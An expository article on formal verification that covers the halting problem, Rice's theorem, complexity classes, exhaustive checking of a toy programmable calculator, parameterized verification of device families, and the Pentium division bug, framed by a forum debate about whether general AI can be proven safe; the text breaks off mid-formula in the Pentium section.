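# Verifying one device and verifying every program: calculators, circuits and neural networks

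## Checking one program and checking every program

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program or an electronic circuit, as modelled, does what it should. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers and operating systems. A theorem in computability theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with what algorithms can do, states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property. The theorem does not rule out formal verification, because it concerns a single method that must work on infinitely many programs, while an engineer's proof usually covers only one.

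### Programs, circuits, specifications and proofs

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine carries out step by step, possibly repeating some of them without limit. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, each of which turns a few bits (0s and 1s) into one bit. A specification is a precise statement of what a program or circuit must or must never do. A proof is a chain of logical steps from a description of the program or circuit to the conclusion that it meets the specification. Each step is simple enough to check on its own.

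Binary search, a lecture example in *Analyzing Programs* (Vadhan, 2021), illustrates all of these on a small scale. The program searches a sorted list for a number, the key, between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. On each pass it compares the key with the entry at the midpoint m = (l + u)/2, rounded down. If the two are equal, it returns 1. If the entry is larger than the key, u becomes m; if it is smaller, l becomes m + 1. When the bounds meet, the program returns 0. The specification is that for every sorted list, pair of bounds and key, the program returns 1 exactly when the key is in the part of the list between the bounds.

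Nobody can test this on every input. Vadhan notes that the bounds alone allow roughly 2⁶⁴ combinations on a machine with 32-bit numbers. A proof covers every input at once. Central to it is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, in this case 0 ≤ l ≤ u. Whenever l is less than u, the midpoint m satisfies l ≤ m < u, so lowering u to m or raising l to m + 1 keeps the bounds in order for a list of any length.

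It also relies on ordinary addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, sums wrap round at 2³², so with l = 2³¹ and u = 2³¹ + 2 the sum is 2 and the midpoint is 1, below both bounds. If the entry at position 1 is larger than the key, u drops to 1 while l stays at 2³¹, and the invariant fails. An automatic solver finds this bug if its user supplies the rules of 32-bit arithmetic, but finds nothing wrong if the user supplies the rules for whole numbers. That is why the definition of formal verification includes the words "as modelled".

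### Three meanings of "all"

The proof about binary search covers all inputs to one program. In arguments about verification, people also use "all" to mean every program someone might load into one device, or every device of a kind, such as all pocket calculators or all neural networks. "This calculator adds correctly" is a claim about all inputs. "This calculator never freezes, whatever program its owner types in" is a claim about all loaded programs. "One method can determine, for any calculator anyone might build, whether it can freeze" is a claim about all devices, and proving either of the other claims doesn't help to prove it.

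Fixing the device does not always make the question about loaded programs easier. Some machines are universal, meaning they accept the text of any program as part of their input and carry it out. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the question of which inputs make one fixed universal machine stop is equivalent to the same question about all machines, because the universal machine stops on "program e with input x" exactly when e stops on x. This assumes unlimited memory. A real device has a fixed amount, and that limit makes a complete check of the calculator in the next section possible.

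### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, given the text of a program p and an input x, whether p ever stops when run on x. A decision procedure for it would be an algorithm that stops with the correct yes or no for every p and x. No such algorithm exists, so mathematicians call the problem undecidable.

The proof uses self-reference. Suppose that H is such a procedure, so that H(p, x) returns yes if p stops on x and no if it does not. A program is a piece of text, and a piece of text can serve as an input, so H(p, p) makes sense. Anyone who had H could then write this program:

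```
Q(p):
    if H(p, p) = yes, loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

Q can be run on its own text. If H(Q, Q) returns yes, Q loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If H(Q, Q) returns no, Q stops at once, so the answer is again wrong. Both cases contradict the assumption that H always returns a correct yes or no, so H cannot exist.

Strachey (1965) gave the argument in a few lines of code in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Alan Turing had told him a proof in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten it. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in it. The machines in that paper were meant to run forever, and Turing proved that closely related problems were undecidable. Stephen Kleene published the self-reference argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

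*The Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, a set of draft lecture notes, lists four requirements on H: it must always return an answer, never return both answers, be right when it returns yes, and be right when it returns no. Each requirement matters. Without the first, for example, the problem is easy, because H could run p on x and return yes if p stops. It would eventually return yes for every program that stops, but it could never return no, because a program that has already run for a year may stop in the next second.

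The troublesome program Q is also different for each checker H. Suppose H is never wrong but sometimes fails to return an answer. Either answer about its own Q would be wrong, so H returns nothing, and Q stays stuck on its first line forever. Anyone who knows that H is never wrong can therefore prove that Q never stops. They can add this fact to H to make a better checker, which will fail to answer for a different program.

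### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that a broad class of questions about programs is undecidable, as halting is. A property is semantic if it depends only on the input-output function that a program computes, and not on how the program is written. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. In modern terms, Rice's theorem is that no nontrivial semantic property has a decision procedure that works for all programs. Examples of such properties are "returns the square of every input", "returns 1 for some input" and "computes the same function as this other program".

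The proof is a reduction: it turns any decision procedure for the property into a decision procedure for halting, which cannot exist. The version here follows Erickson (2016), in *Undecidability*. Take the property "returns the square of every input". A program that loops forever on every input lacks it. A program Y that multiplies its input by itself has it. Now take any machine M and any input w, and write a new program:

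```
B(x):
    run M on w and throw away the result
    return Y(x)
```

We can write B by mechanically editing the texts of M and Y, without running B. If M stops on w, B reaches its second line for every x and returns what Y returns, so B has the property. If M never stops on w, B never reaches its second line for any x. It then computes the same function as the endless loop, which has no outputs, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could decide whether B returns squares could therefore decide whether M stops on w.

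The same argument works for any other nontrivial semantic property that the endless loop lacks, with Y as a program that has the property. If the endless loop has the property, as it does with "never returns 1", the argument applies to the opposite property instead, because swapping yes and no turns a decision procedure for one into a decision procedure for the other.

Banning endless loops would not help. Rice showed that even for programs that stop on every input, no general method can answer nontrivial questions about the whole set of values a program produces. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay based on a conference talk, gives a ten-line example. Every loop counts down to a stop, and the only arithmetic is subtraction. But the program crashes exactly when its input is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If integers can be any size, proving that it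 never crashes amounts to proving Goldbach's conjecture, an eighteenth-century problem in number theory.

### What the theorems leave open

Right after stating his result in plain words, Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The binary search program is one such case. Each pass shrinks the gap between the bounds, which proves that the program stops on every input. Entire categories of programs are guaranteed to stop, but *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter article for programmers, says that people often misread the halting problem to mean that nobody can know whether a program will stop without running it.

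A single question cannot be undecidable. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, remarks that for any one yes-or-no question some algorithm gives the right output, even if nobody knows which one. One program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of the two is correct. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with an appendix on undecidability, extends this to any finite number of questions. For ν questions there are 2^ν possible lists of answers, and some program prints the correct one.

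Knowing that a problem is decidable can therefore be of little practical use. Erickson considers the problem of deciding, for any given number n, whether the binary digits of π contain n ones in a row. If the longest run of ones has length N, the correct program answers yes for n up to N and no for anything larger. If there is no longest run, the correct program always answers yes. One of these simple programs must be correct, but Erickson's proof doesn't show which one.

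Some statements about all programs can still be proved despite these theorems. For example, it is easy to prove that every program without loops, backward jumps or calls stops. The halting theorem is also a statement about all programs, namely that none of them decides halting. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a computer through a proof of this theorem, and the computer checked the steps.

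Logicians also use "undecidable" for single statements, meaning that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute them. Poonen explains how the two uses connect. Suppose a computer can list the axioms, they prove no false answers to the halting problem, and for every program and input they prove either "it stops" or "it does not stop". Then a computer could decide halting by generating the theorems one by one until it found the answer for the given program and input. Since no program can decide halting, axioms that meet the first two conditions must leave infinitely many cases unsettled. The standard axioms of mathematics cannot even settle the behaviour of certain individual machines, and the busy beaver project, a later case, encounters this limit.

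Rice's theorem also does not apply to properties that are not semantic. One can tell whether a program's text contains a division by reading it, and whether the program stops within five steps on a particular input by running it for five steps. Neither property is semantic, because two programs can compute the same function and differ on both. Some properties outside the theorem are still undecidable. Erickson gives two examples about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along an endless tape. An algorithm can decide whether the head ever moves left on a given input, because if it only moves right, it soon reads nothing but blank tape and the machine must start repeating itself. No algorithm can decide whether the head ever moves left three times in a row, because one can rewrite any machine so that it does this only when it accepts its input.

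### Decidable but hard

The halting problem becomes decidable when running time is limited, but a version of the argument still limits how quickly it can be decided. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* sketches this version. Suppose that a procedure could determine, for any program, whether it stops within n steps, and could do so in at most n − 2 steps. One can then write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, stops at once if the result is no, and idles for n steps if the result is yes, so either result is wrong. The sketch ignores the overhead of one program simulating another, but it is still true that no general method is much faster than running the program and watching whether it stops.

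Complexity theory classifies problems by how the computing resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. The cases below involve six of its classes. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of that length, and "exponential" means growing no faster than 2 raised to such a power.

- **P:** an algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time.
- **NP:** every yes has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
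- **coNP:** every no has such a certificate.
- **PSPACE:** an algorithm finds the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP:** as NP, but the certificate and the time to check it may be exponential.
- **EXPSPACE:** an algorithm finds the answer with an exponential amount of memory.

Whether some input makes a circuit violate its specification is an NP question when a quick test can recognise a violation, because the offending input is the certificate. Whether every input satisfies the specification is then a coNP question. Once someone has found an input that triggers a bug, it is easy to show that the bug exists, but there may be no short proof that a circuit has no bugs. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that all the always-true formulas of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", have short proofs only if NP and coNP are the same class.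 Most researchers expect that they are not.

Whether P and NP are the same class is still an open question. Maier (2026) describes it in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* as whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971. On 28 November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of results too dangerous to publish, but they also treated P versus NP as unsolved.

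A problem is NP-hard if one can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The other classes have hard and complete problems in the same sense. These labels describe worst-case hardness, a lower bound on the effort that some members of an infinite class require. For NP-hard problems, this bound assumes that P and NP are different. The labels don't measure the difficulty of any particular member. A single neural network or circuit is never "NP-complete", just as a single question is never undecidable, because some program prints the right answer almost immediately.

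One program can be easy to check even when checking every program of its type is hard. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a program with six true-or-false variables, a through f, and a chain of functions that tries both values of each. The result is true if for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d such that for every e there is an f that makes the formula ((a and b) or c) and (not d) and (e or f) true. Deciding the results of such programs, with any number of variables and any formula, is PSPACE-hard. But this one can be decided in a single line, because when a and c are both false, the first bracket is false whatever the other values are, so the program returns false.

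### How verifiers get round the limits

A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification. It is complete if it approves every system that meets the specification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. By Rice's theorem, no verifier for a nontrivial semantic property of all programs can be sound, complete and guaranteed to stop. Vadhan describes the tool that programmers dream of, which would always determine whether any given program meets any given specification, and then lists the restrictions on real tools.

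Many tools give up completeness. One technique, abstract interpretation, replaces the program with a coarser one that has few enough states to search. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the example of a loop that halves a number x if it is even and adds 1 if it is odd. With integers of unlimited size, the loop has infinitely many states. If the tool tracks only whether x is even or odd, four states remain. That is enough to prove that x is even wherever the program halves it, but not to determine whether x is even after the halving, so there the tool has to return "don't know". Type systems, the rules a compiler uses to reject nonsensical code, involve a similar trade-off. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) mentions a function that applies its argument to itself, which common type systems reject even though it can run without error.

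Incompleteness leads to false alarms. Keeping them down was a main design aim for *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, which deals with programs of a few hundred thousand lines, because a person has to look into each alarm. False alarms can also be erratic. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, describes analyses that succeed or fail on seemingly irrelevant details, so that giving the tool more precise information about a program's inputs can make it lose a proof it had found before. Other tools give up soundness. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) notes that they may follow a loop for only a fixed number of passes. This finds bugs but cannot establish that there are none.

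Another option is to restrict which programs the verifier accepts. If it accepts only programs without unbounded loops, or only machines with a fixed number of states, Rice's theorem no longer applies, because its proof relies on a program B that can contain any machine M. How much this helps depends on the restriction. The Goldbach program satisfies the rule that every loop must count down, but that doesn't make it easier to verify.

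A verifier can also require a supplied proof. Finding an invariant may take ingenuity, but checking one is routine, as with the bounds in binary search. The verifier confirms that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it and that it implies the specification. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) traces this division of labour to Rice's theorem. Since no prover can be fully automatic across all programs, the user writes an invariant for each loop whose number of passes is not fixed in advance, and non-experts find this difficult. Automatic tools do find the invariants of many particular loops. A proof checker stays sound even if the person or program that wrote the proof is unreliable, because it rejects any proof with a faulty step.

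Finally, a verifier can accept long running times. For a system with finitely many states, an exhaustive search is sound and complete, and it always stops. But the number of states can double with each bit of memory, so even a short program may have far more states than any computer could visit one by one. Good search methods handle large groups of states together, which works much better on some systems than on others. The worst-case bound does not predict the running time for a particular circuit or network, so engineers usually have to run the search to find out how long it takes.

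## A small programmable calculator, checked in full

A thread on an effective altruism forum discussed an argument that nobody can prove general AI safe. One commenter asked whether Rice's theorem, if it applies to a programmable calculator, makes it impossible to prove that a pocket calculator is safe. Another replied that one can prove things about a given programmable calculator, just not about every possible one. The reply is correct about a given calculator, but whether it is correct about every possible one depends on what "every possible" means. A calculator small enough to check completely makes the different meanings easy to compare.

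### The device

According to Norton's *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, the first hand-held programmable calculator, the HP-65, flew on the Apollo–Soyuz mission in 1975. The toy calculator in this section is much simpler. It has two 8-bit registers, A and B, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255, and its display shows A. A program has eight steps, numbered 0 to 7, and each step is a 4-bit code for one of sixteen instructions. A 3-bit step counter holds the number of the next step, and a 1-bit halt flag records whether the program has stopped.

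```
0  stop               8  A ← A − B
1  A ← 0              9  A ← B
2  B ← 0             10  B ← A
3  A ← A + 1         11  swap A and B
4  A ← A − 1         12  halve A, rounding down
5  B ← B + 1         13  if A = 0, skip the next step
6  B ← B − 1         14  go to step 0
7  A ← A + B         15  do nothing
```

Arithmetic wraps round at 256, so 255 + 1 is 0 and 0 − 1 is 255. The step counter also wraps round, from 7 to 0. The user enters a program and two numbers, presses start, and cannot touch the device while it runs.

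Once a program is loaded, everything that can change fits in 8 + 8 + 3 + 1 = 20 bits, so the device has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. A run that has not stopped after 1,048,576 steps has passed through 1,048,577 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one must be a repeat. Because each state completely determines the next, the run will then repeat the same cycle forever. Running a program for 1,048,576 steps and checking the halt flag therefore shows whether it ever stops.

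Here is a program that stops for some starting numbers and not for others. It ignores steps 4 to 7.

```
0  A ← A − B
1  if A = 0, skip the next step
2  go to step 0
3  stop
```

The program subtracts B from A until A is 0. If B is 1, A always reaches 0, after at most 256 passes. If B is 2 and A is odd, A skips 0 every time and the program never stops. The program stops for 43,691 of the 65,536 pairs of starting numbers. The longest run that stops takes 768 steps, and any run still going after that has already repeated a state.

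This complete check does not conflict with the halting theorem. The theorem's proof needs a program that can take its own text as input. A program for this calculator is 32 bits long and the two registers hold 16 bits, so a user cannot enter one as data. The self-reference argument prevents a machine from containing a perfect checker for its own programs, but it does not prevent a larger machine from checking a smaller one. Bouajjani and Sifakis point out in *Verification Methods for Finite Systems* that the undecidability limit does not hold for finite-state systems. Esparza (2014) explains in *Keeping a Crowd Safe* that Rice's theorem is about programs whose variables range over an infinite domain, typically the integers. The first commenter's premise was therefore mistaken, because strictly speaking Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a calculator with a fixed amount of memory.

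### Every program, and a larger memory

The calculator can hold 2³² different programs, about 4.3 billion. Each has 2²⁰ states, which gives 2⁵² pairs of a program and a state, or about 4.5 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need 52 days, and a thousand such computers would need about 75 minutes. The result would be a complete table of which programs stop from which starting numbers. The same method could answer any other question about what the display can show.

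This does not work for much larger devices. A calculator with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. The argument about repeated states still holds, so whether a program stops is still decidable, but the waiting time it gives is useless because no computer could count that far. Each additional 8-bit register multiplies the number of states by 256, a growth that engineers call state explosion.

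State explosion was the main obstacle for model checking, the automatic search of a system's states for violations of a specification. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, gave a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the state graph, which contains all the states and the steps between them, but the size of that graph is the difficulty. Clarke, Grumberg and Long, in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, recall that the early tools could handle only a few thousand states, too few even for the toy calculator. They report a dramatic increase in the number of states that tools could handle over the following decade.

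Much of the improvement in such tools came from describing a large set of states with one short formula instead of listing them. In the subtraction program, if B is even and A is odd, subtracting B from A leaves an odd number, and wrapping round at 256 does not change that, so A stays odd and never becomes 0. This invariant proves that the program runs forever from 16,384 of the 65,536 starting pairs. The same short proof works for 4,000-bit registers, which have far too many states to search. But a person or a tool has to find the invariant, and many programs have no pattern this simple.

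### A guarantee that covers every program

We now add a third 8-bit register, K, that holds a constant set at the factory, and change instruction 15 from "do nothing" to "A ← K" so that programs can read the constant. Can any program change it?

None of the sixteen instructions writes to K, so no step changes K, whatever the program and state. "K still has its factory value" is therefore an invariant of the device. Proving it takes sixteen short checks, whereas a search through every program and state would now have to cover 2⁶⁰ pairs, because K adds 8 bits. The proof does not depend on the length of the program or the size of the other registers, so it also covers a calculator with a kilobyte of memory. It does depend on the list of instructions being complete, and if pressing a key or loading a program could also change K, the proof would have to cover those events. If the chip behaved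 differently from the list, the proof would not apply to the chip.

"The display never shows 13" is different because its truth depends on the program. Suppose both registers start at 0. A program that only adds B to A leaves the display at 0 forever, while one that adds 1 to A and goes back to step 0 shows 13 after 25 steps. The owner can't settle the question from the instruction list and has to check each program separately, or all 2³² of them.

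An engineer could turn this into a property of the device by adding a circuit that blanks the display whenever A is 13. Then no program could show 13 and the proof would again be short, but the calculator could no longer show the correct answer to 6 + 7. Restricting what programs can do often makes proofs easier, but it also removes some of the device's intended uses.

Rice's theorem would not rule out the proof about K even if the calculator had unlimited memory. "Leaves K alone" is a trivial property, because every program on this calculator has it. It is also not semantic, because K is an internal part of the machine, but non-semantic properties can still be undecidable. Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem* (2022) gives the example of whether a Turing machine writes a 0 to its tape on a given input.

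The proof about K is easy because of the instruction set. If the calculator had a larger memory, K were cell 200, and instruction 15 were "store A in the cell whose number is in B", a program could overwrite the constant by putting 200 in B and running instruction 15. Whether a program ever did this would depend on what it computed. With unlimited memory and programs of any length, no general method could determine whether a given program does this. A small circuit that blocked the store whenever B was 200 would make the proof easy again. Operating systems that isolate unexamined programs from each other rely on similar protection on a much larger scale.

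### Why compact descriptions are hard to check

The toy calculator's state graph has a million points, but its description fits on half a page. Verification is difficult because a short description can define so many states. The general problem is to decide whether any given finite device with m bits of memory can reach a forbidden state, starting from a compact description of the device. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that a checker can solve it with a modest amount of memory and that one can translate every other problem in PSPACE into it.

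The checker needs little memory because it does not have to keep a list of the states it has visited. For a device like the calculator, it can run the device from each starting state in turn, count the steps, and move to the next starting state when the count passes 2ᵐ. It has to store the starting state, the current state and the count, which take roughly 3m bits, or about 60 bits for the toy calculator. The running time, however, can be exponential in m.

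If the user can press buttons while the device runs, a state may have several possible successors, so the checker can't just follow one path. It can still save memory by repeatedly halving the search. To find out whether state s can lead to state t within 2ᵏ steps, it tries every state u as a possible halfway point, checking whether s can lead to u within half the steps and whether u can lead to t within the other half. It does these two checks by the same method, one after the other, so the second can reuse the memory from the first. The halving goes about m levels deep, and at each level the checker stores a few states of m bits each, so it needs on the order of m² bits in total, though the search may take an enormous amount of time.

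For the other half of the result, any problem in PSPACE has an algorithm that solves it with a polynomial number of memory cells. Given a particular input, one can describe a finite device that has exactly that many cells, starts with the input in them, runs the algorithm and enters an alarm state if the answer is yes. Esparza describes such a cell as a small program that stores one symbol, whether the machine's head is there and, if it is, the machine's current control state. Every cell follows the same simple rules and exchanges messages only with its left and right neighbours, so the description of a row of N cells grows roughly in proportion to N. The number of states the row can be in grows exponentially. A fast method for deciding whether such devices can reach an alarm state would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

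Most researchers believe that no such fast method exists, but nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different classes. If they are, it follows that no polynomial-time procedure handles all cases, but methods whose running time lies between polynomial and exponential could still exist. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) therefore overstates the consequence in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, writing that if the classes differ, some specifications allow no sub-exponential verification procedure even for a fixed finite structure. The result is also a worst-case bound on devices of all sizes, and it may matter little for a particular device, as the subtraction program shows.

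### Removing the memory limit

Suppose now that A and B can hold whole numbers of any size, so arithmetic no longer wraps round, and that programs can have any number of steps and jump to any of them. The calculator still has only two registers, but it is now Turing-complete, which means it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

Two registers are enough because a program can pack several numbers into one. To keep track of three numbers i, j and k, it can store 2ⁱ × 3ʲ × 5ᵏ in A. Adding 1 to i then means doubling A, which the program can do by repeatedly taking 1 from A and adding 2 to B until A is 0, and then copying the result back. Testing whether i is 0 means testing whether A is odd. Three numbers are enough to imitate a Turing machine. One holds the symbols to the left of the head, read as the digits of a number, another holds those at the head and to its right, and the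 third is for working space. The imitation is extremely slow, but this doesn't affect whether the program stops.

Computer scientists call this a two-counter machine. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, note that whether such a machine runs forever is undecidable, and that most undecidability proofs in their field start from this fact. The complete check that worked for the small calculator fails here because a run can go on forever without repeating a state. The simplest example is the program that keeps adding 1 to A, though it is easy to prove that this program never stops.

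The calculator is still one device with one short instruction list. The undecidability comes from the programs people can load into it. Fixing the program may not help, because a universal program reads the number in A as another program and its input, and deciding which starting numbers make it stop is as hard as the halting problem. So the claim that one can verify a given calculator is also too simple. Checking the instruction list, as before, can still prove that this calculator never changes K, but no algorithm can determine, for every program its owner might load, whether that program stops.

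Every physical calculator has limited memory and therefore finitely many states. In principle, undecidability is no obstacle to verifying it, because a search would eventually settle every question about its behavior. This is of almost no practical use for a device with 2⁸¹⁹² states, so engineers rely on invariants and other proofs that do not depend on the number of states, the same methods they use for programs with unlimited memory. Treating the memory as unlimited can make a proof simpler, but it can also hide an error, as the overflow bug in binary search showed.

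### One finite device and an unlimited family

If "every possible calculator" means every calculator with finite memory, considered one at a time, the forum reply is wrong in principle. A single algorithm can check any of them by taking the device's description, searching its states and reporting the result. The algorithm always stops with a correct answer, though it may take billions of years. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that exhaustive search decides safety for any specific finite structure.

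The reply is right about a different kind of question, in which one yes or no has to cover an unlimited family of devices. For any Turing machine M, we can define a series of devices D₁, D₂, D₃, …, where Dₙ has n memory cells. When switched on, Dₙ runs M from a blank tape for at most n steps. It raises an alarm if M halts within those steps and otherwise shuts down quietly. The n cells are enough memory because M reads only one cell per step.

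Each of these devices is easy to check. Running D₅₀₀ for 500 steps shows whether it ever raises the alarm. The specification "no device in the series ever raises the alarm" holds exactly when M never halts, because if M halts after t steps, Dₜ and every larger device raise the alarm, and if M never halts, none of them does. A short description of M also describes the whole series, so an algorithm that could decide, for every such series, whether any of its devices ever raises the alarm would solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, even though every device in every series is finite and always shuts down.

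Testing the devices one after another will eventually find an alarm if there is one, but it can never establish that there is none. The halting problem has the same limit, since running a program can show that it halts but not that it never will. For a particular series, a proof that M never halts would establish that there is no alarm.

Logicians found the same limit long before engineers built model checkers. Sentences of first-order logic use "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is" to describe objects and the relations between them. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with a complete list of which relations hold among them. One can check whether a sentence is true in one finite structure by going through its objects. But Trakhtenbrot (1950), in *Impossibility of an Algorithm for the Decision Problem in Finite Classes*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order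 sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

Gumbau Mezquita outlines a proof that uses, for a given machine M, a sentence about moments in time and cells on a tape. The sentence states that M starts correctly, that every later moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M halts at some moment. A finite structure in which this sentence is true is a complete record of a halting run, so one exists exactly when M halts. The opposite sentence, "this is not a record of a halting run of M", is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A structure with n moments corresponds to device Dₙ in the series.

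It follows that no proof system can prove exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure. If one could, an algorithm could decide whether a sentence is true in every finite structure by searching for a proof and a finite counterexample at the same time, since one of the two must exist. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that a complete proof system does exist for sentences true in all structures, finite and infinite, so leaving out the infinite structures makes the task harder. Rybakov and Shkatov give a simple proof that the theorem holds even when sentences may use only three variables.

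Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved the corresponding limit for verification. A concurrent system consists of several processes that run at the same time, and its designers often want it to work for any number of them. Researchers now call the general problem parameterized verification: given a recipe that yields a finite system for each number n, decide whether all of the systems meet a specification. Apt and Kozen showed that this problem is undecidable. The survey *Model checking and abstraction to the aid of parameterized systems* describes combinations of methods that often reduce an unlimited family to a finite-state problem, so its inference that such verification "cannot be automated" is too strong if it means that automatic tools can never succeed.

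### Families made of identical parts

Ordinary engineering components are enough to build a family like the devices Dₙ, whose designer built them around a Turing machine to get a contradiction. Esparza's row of tape cells is such a family, because every cell runs the same small finite program, apart from its position number, and only the number of cells varies. If M accepts its input, it uses only finitely many cells, so a long enough row eventually reaches the accepting state; otherwise no row does. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar construction for two-counter machines, in which one process acts as the controller and n others jointly store the counters. The counters cannot exceed n within n steps, so the n + 1 processes can imitate n steps of the machine.

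*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) finds the same pattern in algorithms that separate computers carry out together in a series of rounds. For one class of specifications, checking a fixed instance is decidable because it reduces to searching a finite-state system, but checking all instances at once is undecidable.

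Whether a family can be checked depends heavily on how its members communicate. Esparza's row of cells works only because each cell knows its position and can address its neighbours. If the processes have no identities, an algorithm can answer some questions about them. Suppose that any process can broadcast a message that all the others must react to, and we want to know whether a crowd of processes of some size can ever bring one of its members into an unsafe state. Since the processes are interchangeable, we only need to count how many are in each state. Extra processes cannot prevent a sequence of broadcasts that leads to the unsafe state, so if a small crowd can get there, a larger one that contains it can too. A finite list of the smallest dangerous crowds therefore describes all the dangerous ones. The algorithm starts with a crowd that has one process in the unsafe state and works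 backwards, adding the smallest crowds that can lead to those already on the list. A theorem guarantees that it eventually finds no new crowds to add, at which point it has covered crowds of every size.

This procedure decides the problem for an infinite family, but it can be too slow to use. Sylvain Schmitz and Philippe Schnoebelen proved that its worst-case running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, meaning any function a program can compute using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. Exponentials and towers of exponentials of any height are primitive recursive. If the processes communicate through a shared variable that they can lock, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which is far easier but still very hard. The problem for a single finite device is PSPACE-complete, which is easier still.

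Some families have a cutoff, a size beyond which no new kind of error can appear. Bloem and colleagues give the example of processes in a ring that pass around a token carrying no information. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found that, for certain kinds of specification, checking rings up to a fixed size is enough. That size is between 2 and 5 and depends on the specification, not on the program each process runs. Checking these few small rings therefore proves the property even for a ring of a million processes. But if the token can carry a message, the processes can use it to imitate a Turing machine, and the problem becomes undecidable again.

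When no cutoff is known, a tool can still look for a pattern in the small cases. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes a method that constructs controllers for several values of a parameter, along with proofs that they are correct. The method then generalises these into a candidate controller and a candidate proof for all values. If the proof fails, it adds another value and tries again. The general problem is undecidable for nearly the same reason as with the devices Dₙ, because one can construct a family in which member n violates its specification exactly when a given machine halts within n steps. Under suitable restrictions on the arithmetic, an algorithm can decide whether a candidate proof is correct, but the search for a correct one may never end.

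## The Pentium divider: checking one circuit

The arithmetic circuits in a real processor accept far too many inputs to test every one, as was possible with the toy calculator. A well-known example is the divider in Intel's Pentium, a processor launched in 1993. The divider is one fixed circuit with one task, so verifying it means showing that it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers someone might divide. It gave wrong answers for a few of those pairs, and Intel did not notice before selling the chip.

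### The fault

MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, a reprint of an article from early 1995, gives the best-known case:

```
4195835 / 3145727 = 1.33382044...   correct
4195835 / 3145727 = 1.33373906...   on the Pentium
```

Dividing 4195835 by 3145727 and multiplying the quotient by 3145727 should give back 4195835. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, reported that a Pentium computer gave 4195579, which is 256 too low.

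Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed inconsistencies in June 1994 while adding up the reciprocals of prime numbers. He suspected his programs, then the compiler, the operating system and the motherboard, before concluding in October that the processor was at fault. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip under a microscope, Intel's engineers had found the fault in May and quietly corrected the design for later chips. After Nicely's emails reached the internet, Andreas Kaiser posted two dozen numbers whose reciprocals the Pentium got wrong. Tim Coe, who designed arithmetic circuits at another company, worked out from Kaiser's list how the divider must operate. He wrote a software model of the divider and used it to predict the example above. He didn't own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer store to confirm the prediction.

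Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly agrees with Intel about the risk, since Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the fault in ordinary use. In December 1994 Intel agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked, and its *1994* annual report records a charge of $475 million for replacements and write-offs.

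### Division with a lookup table

In school long division, we pick a digit of the quotient, subtract that multiple of the divisor, shift the remainder one place and repeat. The Pentium does this in base 4, which yields two bits of the quotient per step. Its method, SRT division, is named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who devised it independently in the 1950s. Each quotient digit is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the negative digits let the circuit pick a digit that is slightly too large and compensate at the next step.

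Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, states the method for a dividend p and a divisor d that both lie between 1 and 2. Other numbers differ from these only by powers of 2, which the processor handles separately. The first remainder p₀ is p itself. At step k the circuit picks a digit qₖ and computes the next remainder:

pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd)

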